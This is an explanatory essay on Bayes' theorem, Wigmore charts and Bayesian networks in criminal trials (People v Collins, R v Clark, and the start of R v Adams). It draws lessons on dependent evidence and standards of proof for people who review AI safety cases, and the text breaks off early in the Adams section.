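# Probabilistic evidence graphs in court and what they teach reviewers of AI safety cases

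## How evidence graphs, Bayes' theorem and safety cases work

An evidence graph is a diagram of how separate items of evidence bear on a conclusion. In 1913 the American jurist John Henry Wigmore published a method for drawing one, to help lawyers see why a large amount of testimony should or should not persuade a jury. Since the late 1980s legal scholars have also attached probabilities to such graphs, hoping to calculate how strongly the evidence as a whole supports a verdict. This work is part of legal probabilism, the wider use of probability theory to analyse trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the idea to the early eighteenth century, though the first systematic treatments of trial evidence date from around 1970. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe attacked legal probabilism in 1971 as "trial by mathematics", and most legal scholars still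 do not accept it.

Safety engineers have a similar problem. The operator of a nuclear plant or an oil platform has to show from designs, test results and procedures that the facility is acceptably safe. This written argument is called a safety case, and companies that build advanced AI systems have begun to write them too. Courts have been combining uncertain evidence for much longer, and their mistakes are unusually well documented because appeal judges have to explain in writing what went wrong.

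### Bayes' theorem and the prosecutor's fallacy

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Its most convenient form for trials uses odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

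Suppose that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of people who did not leave the blood would match it by chance. The probability that the defendant left the blood also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence gives the defendant a 1% chance of being the source, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Anyone who left the blood will match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of about 17%. Concluding from the 5% figure alone that the probability is 95% is the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the probability of the evidence given innocence as if it were the probability of innocence given the evidence.

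Counting people gives the same result. Of 100 possible sources, one left the blood and matches, and about five of the other 99 match by chance. The defendant is one of these roughly six people, and the blood test doesn't distinguish him from the other five.

Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake. In a town of 10,000 people, 5% is 500 people, so counsel might argue that the match is worthless because the defendant is only one of 500 candidates. But the match has raised the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. If the police had already narrowed the field to 100 people, the same match would raise it from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6. The match multiplies the odds by about 20 in both cases, but the final odds also depend on what they were before the match.

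Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the probability of the evidence both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prosecutor in a child abuse case who points out that the child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do this. To know whether the rocking is evidence of abuse, we also need the percentage of abused children who rock. If that is also 3%, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

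The meaning of a likelihood ratio also depends on which hypotheses it compares. A blood match is evidence about whether the defendant left the blood, but it doesn't settle what he did at the scene, let alone whether he is guilty of the crime charged. Forensic scientists call these source, activity and offence hypotheses, and the same evidence can give a large ratio for the source hypothesis and a weak one for the offence hypothesis. Posterior odds give the probability of each hypothesis only if the two hypotheses cover every possibility. If Fred and Bill are the only suspects for a fatal blow, evidence that the victim had a bad heart may leave the odds between them unchanged while making it less likely that either of them killed him.

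Bayes' theorem does not supply the prior odds. An analyst who cannot defend one exact figure can use sensitivity analysis, which means trying a range of priors to see whether the conclusion changes. In *State v Boyd*, a 1983 American paternity case, the chance that an unrelated man would match the child's genes as the defendant did was about 1 in 1,121. With that figure, the probability of paternity exceeds 90% for any prior above roughly 0.8%. The mother's testimony alone would put the prior well above that, so the parties had little reason to argue about its exact value. The exact prior matters much more when the evidence is weaker.

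### Two witnesses

The odds form makes it easy to combine several items of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, a hair match has a likelihood ratio of 40 and a DNA match has one of 200, the posterior odds are 8 to 1. But the multiplication is valid only if the two items are conditionally independent, meaning that whether we assume the hypothesis is true or false, learning one item does not change the probability of the other.

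In an invented case, the question is whether the defendant was outside a shop at nine o'clock. Anna and Ben each testify that they saw him there. Each would say so with probability 0.8 if he was there, and with probability 0.08, by mistake, if he was not. Each witness's testimony therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10.

If Anna and Ben watched and erred independently, the probability that both place the defendant at the shop is 0.64 if he was there and 0.0064 if he was not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. If Ben saw nothing and merely repeats what Anna told him, the probability that both name the defendant is the probability that Anna does, 0.8 if he was there and 0.08 if he was not, and the likelihood ratio is 10. With prior odds of 1 to 100, two independent witnesses raise the probability that he was there to 50%, but only to about 9% if Ben is repeating Anna.

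Real dependence usually falls between these extremes, and even partial copying can remove most of the second witness's value. If Ben repeats Anna half the time and reports his own observation the other half, the combined ratio is about 17, much nearer to 10 than to 100. A second witness adds value because two independent witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake, and even occasional copying makes a shared mistake fairly likely.

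Conditional independence is a narrower idea than plain independence. If you don't know where the defendant was and you hear Anna's statement, you have good reason to expect Ben to agree with her, because the defendant's presence would explain both statements. This connection is harmless. Dependence is harmful when it remains even after you know whether the defendant was there, which can happen even if the witnesses have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two security cameras trained on the same spot. If a man who resembles the defendant walks past the first camera, he probably walks past the second too, so the second recording adds little to the first.

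### The same evidence as a Wigmore chart and as a Bayesian network

A Wigmore chart shows the steps of inference from the evidence to the fact to be proved. For the two witnesses, the proposition that the defendant was outside the shop at nine goes at the top. A square on the left stands for Anna's testimony. An arrow runs up from it to a circle, "Anna saw the defendant", and another arrow runs from there to the top. The analyst writes a G beside the first arrow for the generalisation that justifies the step, which is that people who testify that they saw someone usually did. Ben's testimony has a matching chain on the right. If the defence shows that Ben was only repeating Anna, the analyst redraws his chain so that it leads to "Anna told Ben that she saw the defendant" and from there into hers. The inference to the proposition then depends entirely on Anna's eyesight and honesty.

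Wigmore's notation was daunting, with 22 symbols just for how strong each inference seemed to him. *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (Roberts and Aitken, 2014), a guide for the Royal Statistical Society, recommends about ten symbols in all and drops the ones for strength. In this version, the prosecution's argument runs vertically and defence objections branch off sideways. An objection may explain a fact away, deny it, or offer a rival account, and it succeeds if it blocks the route to the conclusion at the top. The chart also exposes steps that prose can hide. An inference with no evidence beneath it is visibly unsupported, and a generalisation that everyone took for granted has to be written down, which may make it look weaker than expected.

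The drawback of this simplicity is that the chart does not measure strength. Roberts and Aitken point out that having five lines of argument lead to the same circle does not make the conclusion any stronger than one that rests on a single good witness. There is also no single correct chart for a case, and two careful analysts will draw different ones from the same file.

A Bayesian network is also a graph, but its parts have a stricter meaning. Each node is an uncertain statement, each arrow marks a direct probabilistic dependence, and no path of arrows may loop back to its start. Every node has a table of probabilities. If no arrows point to the node, the table gives its prior probability. Otherwise, the table gives the node's probability for every combination of states of its "parents", the nodes whose arrows point to it.

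In the network for the two witnesses, one arrow runs from "defendant at the shop" to "Anna says so" and another runs from it to "Ben says so". The arrows point down from the hypothesis to the evidence, the reverse of the Wigmore chart, because the tables hold the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. Roberts and Aitken value this feature, since a forensic scientist should testify to exactly that quantity and leave the probability of guilt to the court. The absence of an arrow between Anna and Ben is an assertion that they are conditionally independent. An analyst who suspects copying must add an arrow from Anna to Ben, and Ben's table then grows from two entries to four:

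| Was the defendant there, and what did Anna say? | Probability that Ben says "he was there", if Ben is independent | If Ben repeats Anna half the time | If Ben always repeats Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| There; Anna says yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| There; Anna says no | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Not there; Anna says yes | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Not there; Anna says no | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio when both say yes | 100 | about 17 | 10 |

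The Wigmore chart can record that Ben may have copied Anna, but only the network shows how much the copying would weaken the evidence. Software can calculate the probabilities for graphs far too large to work out by hand, and they are often lower than people expect. In one small network from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prior probability of guilt is 1%, the suspect's blood type matches the crime stain, and an eyewitness places the suspect near the scene. The matching blood type would occur in 6.3% of innocent people, and the witness is not very reliable. Even with both pieces of evidence, the probability of guilt is only about 22%.

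In return, the analyst has to fill in the tables. A node with two yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of the four combinations of their values, a node with five needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Databases can supply some of these probabilities, notably for DNA. Many others are somebody's judgement, such as the probability that Ben would name the defendant if the defendant was absent and Anna had kept quiet. The resulting posterior probability looks equally precise whether its inputs came from data or judgement.

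Scholars disagree about how far this limits the method. *Bayes and the Law* (2016) says Bayesian reasoning has had little effect on legal practice partly because lawyers misunderstand it and partly because modern computing has been adopted slowly, and recommends Bayesian networks to address this. The mathematician Ronald Meester is more doubtful. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (2019), he comments on two Bayesian analyses of the Simonshaven case, a Dutch killing, and agrees that the approach can guard against neglecting dependence. But he considers a Bayesian analysis of a full case infeasible because the numbers are too hard to justify. Both positions are compatible with using a network's structure to find hidden dependence without relying on its final figure.

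### Standards of proof and who applies them

Even a well-founded probability cannot decide a case without rules on who must prove what (the burden of proof) and how strongly (the standard of proof). In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil trials, the claimant need only prove their case on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The same killing can therefore lead to different outcomes in criminal and civil court. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victims' families later won a civil suit against him. Some American civil cases with especially serious consequences, such as committing a person to hospital against their will, use an intermediate standard of "clear and convincing evidence".

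Legal probabilists read these standards as thresholds. The civil standard becomes a probability above 50%, and the criminal standard becomes something like 90% or 95%. One derivation starts from the harm each kind of error does. A conviction makes sense only if its expected harm, given the chance that the defendant is innocent, is lower than the expected harm of an acquittal, given the chance that he is guilty. The odds of guilt must therefore exceed the ratio of the harm of a wrongful conviction to the harm of a wrongful acquittal. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be when two companies dispute a debt, it is 50%.

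Courts have mostly declined to put a number on reasonable doubt, and some judges refuse to define it. Many philosophers think a number would be the wrong kind of standard. Some argue that the side whose account best explains the evidence should win. Others argue that a verdict requires evidence that has survived challenges specific to the case, and that a high probability is not enough without it.

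The standard also has to suit the person who applies it. Juries and lay magistrates decide the facts in British criminal trials, and the law expects them to use ordinary common sense. For that reason, the English Court of Appeal objected in *R v Adams* to giving jurors a formula. Professional judges decide the facts in most English civil trials and in Dutch criminal trials, and they must give reasons that a higher court can examine. Expert witnesses can report how probable their findings are under each side's hypothesis, but the jury or judge must decide the facts.

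### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects the growth of the practice with three British disasters: the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the factory explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Older safety standards mostly told a company which tests and documents to produce. According to the computer scientist John Rushby in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the novelty of a safety case is that the company must also argue explicitly that this evidence is enough.

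The argument starts from a top claim, for example that an AI model is acceptably safe to release to the public. Subclaims support the claim above them. One might be that the model cannot give a novice useful help with a cyberattack, and another that the company's monitoring would catch most attempts at misuse. The bottom level is evidence, such as the model's scores on a set of hacking tasks. An argument step links each level to the one above and must show why the lower items justify the higher, such as why a model that fails those tasks would also fail in a real attack. Engineers usually describe the structure as a tree, but Rushby (2016) notes that one item of evidence may support several steps. A flaw in that item can then weaken two branches that look separate.

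This layout draws partly on legal reasoning. Safety engineers built on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought formal logic was a poor guide to practical argument and took legal reasoning as his example instead. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the comparison with jurisprudence was "something more than a mere analogy". In Toulmin's best-known illustration, the claim is that Harry is a British subject and the datum is that he was born in Bermuda. The "warrant" connecting them is that people born in Bermuda are generally British. The argument also allows for rebuttals, such as that Harry's parents were foreigners or that he has since become an American.

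The rebuttal is close to what safety engineers call a defeater, a specific doubt that breaks a step of the argument if it holds. For example, the testers may have given up on the hacking tasks too early, or the tasks may be unlike real attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want safety case writers to record such doubts and show how they explored and resolved each one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example with a table of defeaters for an AI safety case at a company named RobotCorp. In one entry, two claims rest on the same proxy evaluation, a test that stands in for the ability of real concern, rather than on independent evaluations, just as Ben repeats Anna. Like a Wigmore chart, the entry identifies the shared source but doesn't measure how much support the case loses.

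How much a defeater weakens a safety case depends on the rest of the argument. Many of the defeaters in the RobotCorp table would defeat a pure inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. They weaken RobotCorp's case less because it also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

A safety case may contain probabilities of failure, such as the chance that a reactor's cooling system breaks down in a given year. The assessor's confidence that the claims in the case are true is a separate matter, and need not be expressed as a number. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, proposes that assessors accept an item of evidence once its credibility passes a threshold, and then treat it as a premise in an ordinary deduction. However, small doubts accumulate. If a top claim depends on ten independent subclaims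 and each is 95% probable, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore allow assessors to calculate a probability for the top claim as a measure of confidence, but only after they have found the argument logically sound.

AI companies took up safety cases recently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that much of this work uses the name without enough of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one part of the argument for its safety. They object that AI safety cases tend to begin when the model is finished and to argue that it is safe because testers found nothing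 wrong.

In a safety case, whoever claims that the system is safe has the burden of proof. The developer is in the prosecutor's position, and a critic, like defence counsel, can succeed by undermining one necessary step. In the nuclear industry a regulator judges whether the case is good enough, but an AI company that writes a safety case under its own framework may also decide whether to accept it. The standard of proof is less settled than either of the legal ones, because "acceptably safe" has no meaning until someone says how much risk is acceptable. By the arithmetic that gave 90% for a criminal trial, if releasing a dangerous system is 999 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer would need to show that the system is safe with a probability above 99.9%.

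## People v Collins and R v Clark: multiplying probabilities that were not independent

In a Californian robbery trial in 1964 and an English murder trial in 1999, prosecution witnesses multiplied probabilities as if the facts behind them were independent, when they were not. This gave them figures of 1 in 12 million and 1 in 73 million, and both juries convicted. Appeal courts later overturned both verdicts, though the statistics were not the main reason in the English case.

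### People v Collins

On 18 June 1964 somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She looked up and saw a young woman with blonde hair running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail leave the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police later arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, an interracial couple with a yellow car. The identification evidence was weak. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. Bass identified Malcolm at the trial, but admitted he had been unsure at a police line-up where Malcolm had no beard.

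The prosecutor tried to strengthen this evidence by calling a mathematics instructor from a state college. The instructor explained the product rule, which says that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. The chance of rolling a two with one die is 1 in 6, for example, so the chance of rolling two in a row is 1 in 36. The prosecutor then proposed probabilities for six features of the robbers, which Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, lists as follows:

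| Feature | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six, if independent | 1 in 12,000,000 |

The prosecutor invited the jurors to conclude that there was only 1 chance in 12 million that the Collinses were innocent. He added that his figures were conservative and that the real chance was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both of them after five ballots. Malcolm appealed, and in *People v. Collins* (1968) the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction by six votes to one.

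The court's simplest objection was that the prosecutor had no data. The instructor had said he couldn't give a probability for a car being yellow, so the prosecutor made up all six figures and told the jurors to substitute their own if they wished. The judges doubted that anyone could ever collect the right data, because nobody knew which cars and people might have been at the scene.

The multiplication would have been wrong even with accurate figures, because the features were not independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches. If one man in ten is Black and bearded, nearly one man in ten may be Black with both a beard and a moustache, but the product rule gives one in forty. Correcting this alone could change 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3 million. The last feature also overlaps with the others, since a Black man with a white blonde woman is already an interracial couple. Removing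 it as well would give 1 in 3,000, which would be too high because it assumes that people choose partners without regard to race. The right figure depends on how often the features occur together, which nobody had measured.

The calculation also assumed that Brooks and Bass had described the robbers correctly. The court suggested that the driver might have worn a false beard, or that the woman might have been a light-skinned Black woman with bleached hair. Jurors normally weigh such possibilities when deciding whether to believe a witness. The judges feared that few jurors would consider them after hearing a number that seemed to measure guilt.

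Finally, the prosecutor misread his own result. At best, 1 in 12 million was the probability that a randomly chosen couple would match the description. He presented it as the probability that a matching couple was innocent, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. To show the difference, the court calculated how likely it was that a second matching couple existed. If *p* is the probability that a random couple matches and *N* is the number of couples who could have been at the scene, then:

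probability of at least one matching couple = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

probability of exactly one matching couple = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the probability of two or more matching couples. The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the court divided this difference by the probability of at least one. With *p* at 1 in 12 million and *N* at 12 million, the probability of at least one matching couple is about 0.63 and of exactly one about 0.37. The chance of a second couple is therefore about 0.26 divided by 0.63, which the court gave as roughly 41%.

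This answer depends heavily on *N*, which the court admitted it could not determine. The same formula gives only about 8% with 2 million couples and about 69% with 24 million. The lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley objected in 1970 that if one couple in 12 million matches, a population of 12 million must contain just one matching couple. Tribe replied that nobody had counted couples in a known population. The prosecutor's figure was only an estimate of the chance that a couple drawn from an unknown group of suspects would match, and such a group could contain no matching couples, one or several.

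The 41% is not the probability that the Collinses were innocent either, because they could have been guilty even if another couple matched. Calculating the probability of innocence requires a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 6 million. If the prosecutor's figure were correct, the match would multiply the odds of guilt by 12 million, to about 2 to 1. The probability of guilt would then be about 67%, well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

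The court did not ban mathematics from trials, and other courts continued to accept poor calculations. In *State v Coolidge*, decided in New Hampshire the following year, an expert compared particles from a victim's clothing with particles from the defendant's car and clothes. He found matches in 27 of 40 comparisons, took the chance of each as 1 in 10, and multiplied to get 1 in 10^27. He conceded that the samples might not be fully independent, but the court still allowed the evidence. Tribe pointed out a further mistake. The expert should have calculated the chance of finding at least 27 matches in 40 attempts, which was about 10 billion times higher. He had also chosen the 40 particles from a larger collection because they looked similar. With enough particles to choose from, the chance of finding so many matches between unrelated sources could have been one half or more.

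### The proposal to show jurors Bayes' theorem

Finkelstein and Fairley thought bad calculations should be replaced with better ones. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identification Evidence* (1970), they imagined a case in which police find a woman's body in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and the knife that killed her bears a palm print like his. Such prints occur in at most one case in a thousand. Jurors might treat the match as near-certain proof of guilt, or dismiss it because many people in a large city would have similar prints.

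Finkelstein and Fairley proposed that each juror first estimate the probability of guilt from the other evidence. An expert would then show the jury what Bayes' theorem implied for a range of starting points. Some of the results were:

| How common the print is | If the prior is 1% | If the prior is 25% | If the prior is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.9% | 40% | 85.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% | 76.9% | 96.7% |
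| 1 in 1,000 | 90.9% | 99.7% | 99.96% |

A juror who started at 25% because of the quarrel and earlier violence would end at 99.7%. Finkelstein and Fairley found in an informal survey that most people would have reached a higher probability with Bayes' theorem than without it, and concluded that jurors were more likely to give such evidence too little weight than too much.

Laurence Tribe disagreed. As a law clerk he had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion, a fact he did not disclose until 2004. He accepted that Bayes' theorem was valid and that probabilities could apply to past events, but he objected to juries using the theorem. A prior of 50% might mean that a juror had no information, or that the evidence had narrowed the field to two equally likely suspects. Most jurors have no practice in putting such impressions into numbers, and the theorem would turn their guesses into a precise-looking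 answer.

Tribe's most effective objection used the palm-print example. Finkelstein and Fairley had assumed that a guilty boyfriend would certainly leave a recognisable print, though he might have worn gloves or wiped the knife. They had also assumed that if he was innocent, only a coincidence could explain a print like his, though the real killer might have framed him with his own knife. Tribe supposed a 10% chance that a guilty man would leave no matching print, and a 10% chance that an innocent man's print would be there because of a frame-up. The likelihood ratio then falls from 1,000 to about 9, and the probability of guilt falls from 99.7% to 75%. The rarity of the print now hardly affects the result, because on these figures a frame-up is a hundred times more likely than a chance match.

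This was what he meant by numbers crowding out what people cannot measure. Even a correct probability that the boyfriend used the knife does not establish whether he intended to kill, which is essential to a charge of murder. Jurors might focus on the question with a number attached and neglect intent.

Dependence was a problem here too. The police may have charged the boyfriend because of the print, and a juror who knows this may already have counted the print when choosing a prior. Tribe also gave an example in which combining evidence reverses its meaning. A robbery takes fifteen minutes and happens between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness sees the accused in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and another sees him there at 3:20. Either sighting alone would make him look more suspicious. Together they prove him innocent, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have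 committed the robbery. Multiplying the sightings' separate likelihood ratios, both above 1, would instead make him look guiltier.

Other objections would remain even if the calculations were perfect. Jurors are supposed to suspend judgement under the presumption of innocence, but to choose a prior they would have to say how probable guilt is before they had considered all the evidence. By setting a numerical threshold for conviction, the state would also announce how many innocent people it was willing to convict. The prosecutor in *Collins* came close to this when he called reasonable doubt a "hackneyed" idea and said that life would be intolerable without some risk of convicting the innocent.

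Trials also affect how people behave outside court, so a rule that backs the most probable answer in each case can create bad incentives. Tribe considered a pedestrian hit by an unidentified blue bus in a town where one company runs 80% of the blue buses. If that percentage were enough to win, the company would pay for every unexplained blue-bus accident, however carefully its drivers drove, and injured people would have little reason to look for better evidence.

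Several replies to these objections are persuasive. Under Finkelstein and Fairley's proposal, jurors would choose their priors after hearing the other evidence, so they would not have to begin the trial with a guess about guilt. The table could also cover only whether the print was the boyfriend's, leaving the jury to consider a frame-up separately. That would make the calculation sounder but less useful, since the jurors would still have to decide without its help whether the print meant he was the killer.

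Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, argued that excluding calculations does not protect jurors from error, because it leaves them to rely on intuition, which has predictable biases of its own. It takes experiments to find out whether jurors give statistics too much weight or too little. But Thompson and Schumann (1987) found that no earlier study had directly tested how people evaluate figures such as the rarity of a match, so both sides had been arguing largely from impressions for more than fifteen years.

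The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave Tribe perhaps the best reply. He pointed out that Bayes' theorem had shown how much a possible frame-up mattered, so the example demonstrated the value of mathematical analysis as well as the danger of doing it badly. Tribe agreed, and said he objected only to the formal use of such analysis at trial. He also allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time might learn to avoid the distortions he feared from a jury. His case against calculation is therefore much weaker outside the jury room, although the problem of unmeasured risks remains. English judges faced a version of the jury proposal in the 1990s, in *R v Adams*.

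### How R v Clark reached 1 in 73 million

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose first son, Christopher, died suddenly at 11 weeks in December 1996. The pathologist, Alan Williams, attributed the death to a lung infection. Her second son, Harry, died at 8 weeks in January 1998. Williams concluded that somebody had probably shaken Harry, then decided that Christopher's death was unnatural too. Prosecutors charged Clark with murdering both sons.

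At Clark's trial in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, the term for an infant's death that doctors can't explain. He used a study of about 470,000 births that estimated the risk of SIDS at 1 in 8,543 for a baby in a family like the Clarks, where nobody smoked, somebody earned a wage, and the mother was at least 27 or having her first child. Meadow multiplied 8,543 by itself to get a 1 in 73 million chance of two such deaths in a family like theirs. He told the jury that this would happen by chance about once a century, and compared it to backing long-odds winners of the Grand National year after year. The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two.

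Even the starting figure was uncertain. It came from a study of 325 SIDS deaths. In his expert report for Clark's first appeal, *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, the statistician Philip Dawid guessed that perhaps four of these were in families with none of the three risk factors. With so few cases, the true risk could easily be three times as high, and squaring that would give about 1 in 9 million. The researchers had also chosen the three factors that best separated the SIDS babies from the others in the same data. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) warned that using data twice in this way can bias the result.

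The squaring was a more serious mistake. It is valid only if one cot death in a family leaves the next baby's risk unchanged. But brothers share genes and a home, either of which might contain an unknown cause. The first death is evidence of such a cause, so it makes a second death more probable.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1% of families like the Clarks have a hidden risk factor and suffer half of the group's cot deaths. The average risk is still 1 in 8,543, but the risk in families with the factor is about 1 in 170. A family that has lost one baby has a 50% chance of having the factor, so its next baby's risk is about 1 in 340. Two deaths would then occur in about 1 in 2.9 million families, 25 times as often as Meadow calculated, even if nobody knew what the factor was.

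Real data also suggested that cot deaths in the same family were not independent. The mathematics magazine Plus estimated that a family that had already had one cot death had about a 1 in 100 risk of a second. With an overall risk of 1 in 1,303 for a first death, this gives about 1 in 130,000 for two, while squaring the overall risk would give about 1 in 1.7 million. The magazine's estimate implies around five double cot deaths a year in England and Wales. According to The Independent, Clark's lawyers produced a charity's figure of one every 18 months in Britain. The two estimates differ considerably, but both are far more frequent than the once a century that Meadow claimed. He had also applied a figure for families without the three risk factors to all British births.

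### Two rare explanations

Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the probability that Clark was innocent, which would have been wrong even if the figure had been correct. Two sudden infant deaths in one family are very rare whatever the cause, and the jury already knew that both babies had died. The jury needed to know how rare two murders were compared with two natural deaths.

For the first appeal, Dawid applied Meadow's method to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born alive in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. That is about 1 in 46,000, and squaring it gives about 1 in 2 billion for two murders. Anyone who thought 1 in 73 million ruled out two cot deaths would have even more reason to rule out two murders.

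The two figures therefore have to be compared. Dawid (2004), in *Statistics and the Law*, divided 1 in 2 billion by 1 in 73 million to get odds of 0.0365 to 1 in favour of murder. If cot death and murder are the only possible explanations, and there is no other evidence, the probability of guilt is about 3.5%. In Bayes' theorem, the ratio of the two figures is the prior odds. The deaths themselves have a likelihood ratio of 1, because both babies would be dead under either explanation.

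Dawid stressed that his murder figure was as unreliable as Meadow's figure for cot deaths. Murders in one family aren't independent either, since a parent who has killed one child is far more likely than other parents to kill a child. If a first cot death made a second 10 times as likely, and a first murder made a second 1,000 times as likely, the probability of murder would rise from 3.5% to about 78%. The comparison shows that Meadow's figure proved almost nothing by itself, but it doesn't show that Clark was probably innocent.

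Medical evidence could also change the answer. In an illustration with invented figures, Dawid supposed that two cot deaths were three times as likely as two murders, giving a 25% probability of murder. He then supposed that the medical signs would appear in 1 in 20 murder cases and 1 in 100 cot-death cases. This likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds of murder from 1:3 to 5:3, and the probability to 62.5%. The conclusion in the real case therefore depended on how good the medical evidence was.

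### Why the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions

Clark's first appeal failed in October 2000. The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure was flawed, but thought the other evidence against her was overwhelming. They declined to hear Dawid and another statistical expert in person, and one judge remarked that the point was "hardly rocket science". The Royal Statistical Society complained that the judgment still relied on the figure to show that double cot deaths were rare, which was of little use without a figure for double murders.

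Her lawyers then learned that Williams had sent samples of Harry's blood, tissue and spinal fluid for laboratory testing, and that the tests had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. He had left the results out of his statements and told neither side's lawyers. When the jurors asked at trial whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams had returned to the witness box and said that a sample had gone for testing, but not that the results were abnormal.

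At the second appeal, in January 2003, one medical expert testified that Harry could have died of an infection and another disagreed. The judges found both impressive and did not have to choose between them. The Court of Appeal explained in *Clark, R v* (2003) that the jury might have reached a different verdict on Harry if it had known about the results, which made the conviction for his murder unsafe. The court also quashed the conviction for Christopher's murder, because if Harry's death might have been natural, it was no longer safe to conclude that Christopher's was unnatural. The Crown did not seek a retrial.

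The undisclosed results were therefore the court's ground for quashing both convictions. The judges heard only brief argument and no evidence about the statistics. They nevertheless thought it very likely that 1 in 73 million "grossly overstates" the rarity of two natural deaths, and said that the jury should never have heard the figure in the way it did. If the issue had been fully argued, they would probably have treated the statistics as a "quite distinct basis" for allowing the appeal.

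The judges repeated the prosecutor's fallacy in this passage while criticising the statistics. They wrote that if one death was not a cot death, the chance that the other was a cot death was 1 in 8,543. But that figure is the risk that a newborn baby will die a cot death. Once a baby has died suddenly, the chance that the death was a cot death is much higher, because many sudden infant deaths are cot deaths.

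The prosecution also treated related facts as independent when it argued that seven similarities between the deaths were too many to be a coincidence. These included the babies' ages, the time of evening, and the fact that Clark was alone with each baby when she found him. The Court of Appeal observed that young babies spend much of their time alone with their mothers, and that all babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks. It thought only two of the similarities, signs of earlier abuse and signs of recent injury, would be real evidence of guilt if the jury accepted them. Both relied heavily on Williams's post-mortem findings, so doubts about his work weakened the case on both deaths, as a flaw in a shared test can weaken several evaluations of an AI system.

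Two other mothers faced similar charges around the same time, again with Meadow as a prosecution witness. A jury acquitted Trupti Patel in June 2003, and the Court of Appeal freed Angela Cannings that December. In both cases the defence presented evidence of other unexplained infant deaths in the mother's extended family, which suggested a possible inherited cause. This was direct evidence against treating the deaths as independent. But as Dawid noted, all three women had specific medical or genetic evidence on their side, and it is unclear whether challenging the statistics alone would have been enough.

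## R v Adams: asking a jury to calculate guilt

Finkelstein and Fairley's idea of teaching jurors Bayes' theorem reached an English court in January 1995, when Denis Adams stood trial for rape. A DNA match was the only evidence against him, and his lawyers wanted the jury to use the theorem to weigh the match against the evidence in his favour. Two juries heard the theorem explained, and both convicted him. The Court of Appeal then told trial judges not to admit evidence about the theorem in ordinary cases.

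### A DNA match against everything else

In the early hours of 6 April 1991, a stranger raped a woman walking home through a park in a town north of London. She described a clean-shaven white man of about 20 to 25. A laboratory obtained the attacker's DNA profile from a swab, but the profile matched nobody in the police database. According to Doyle, in *Bayes' Theorem*, it matched Adams two years later, when police arrested him over a different sexual offence and added his profile to the database.

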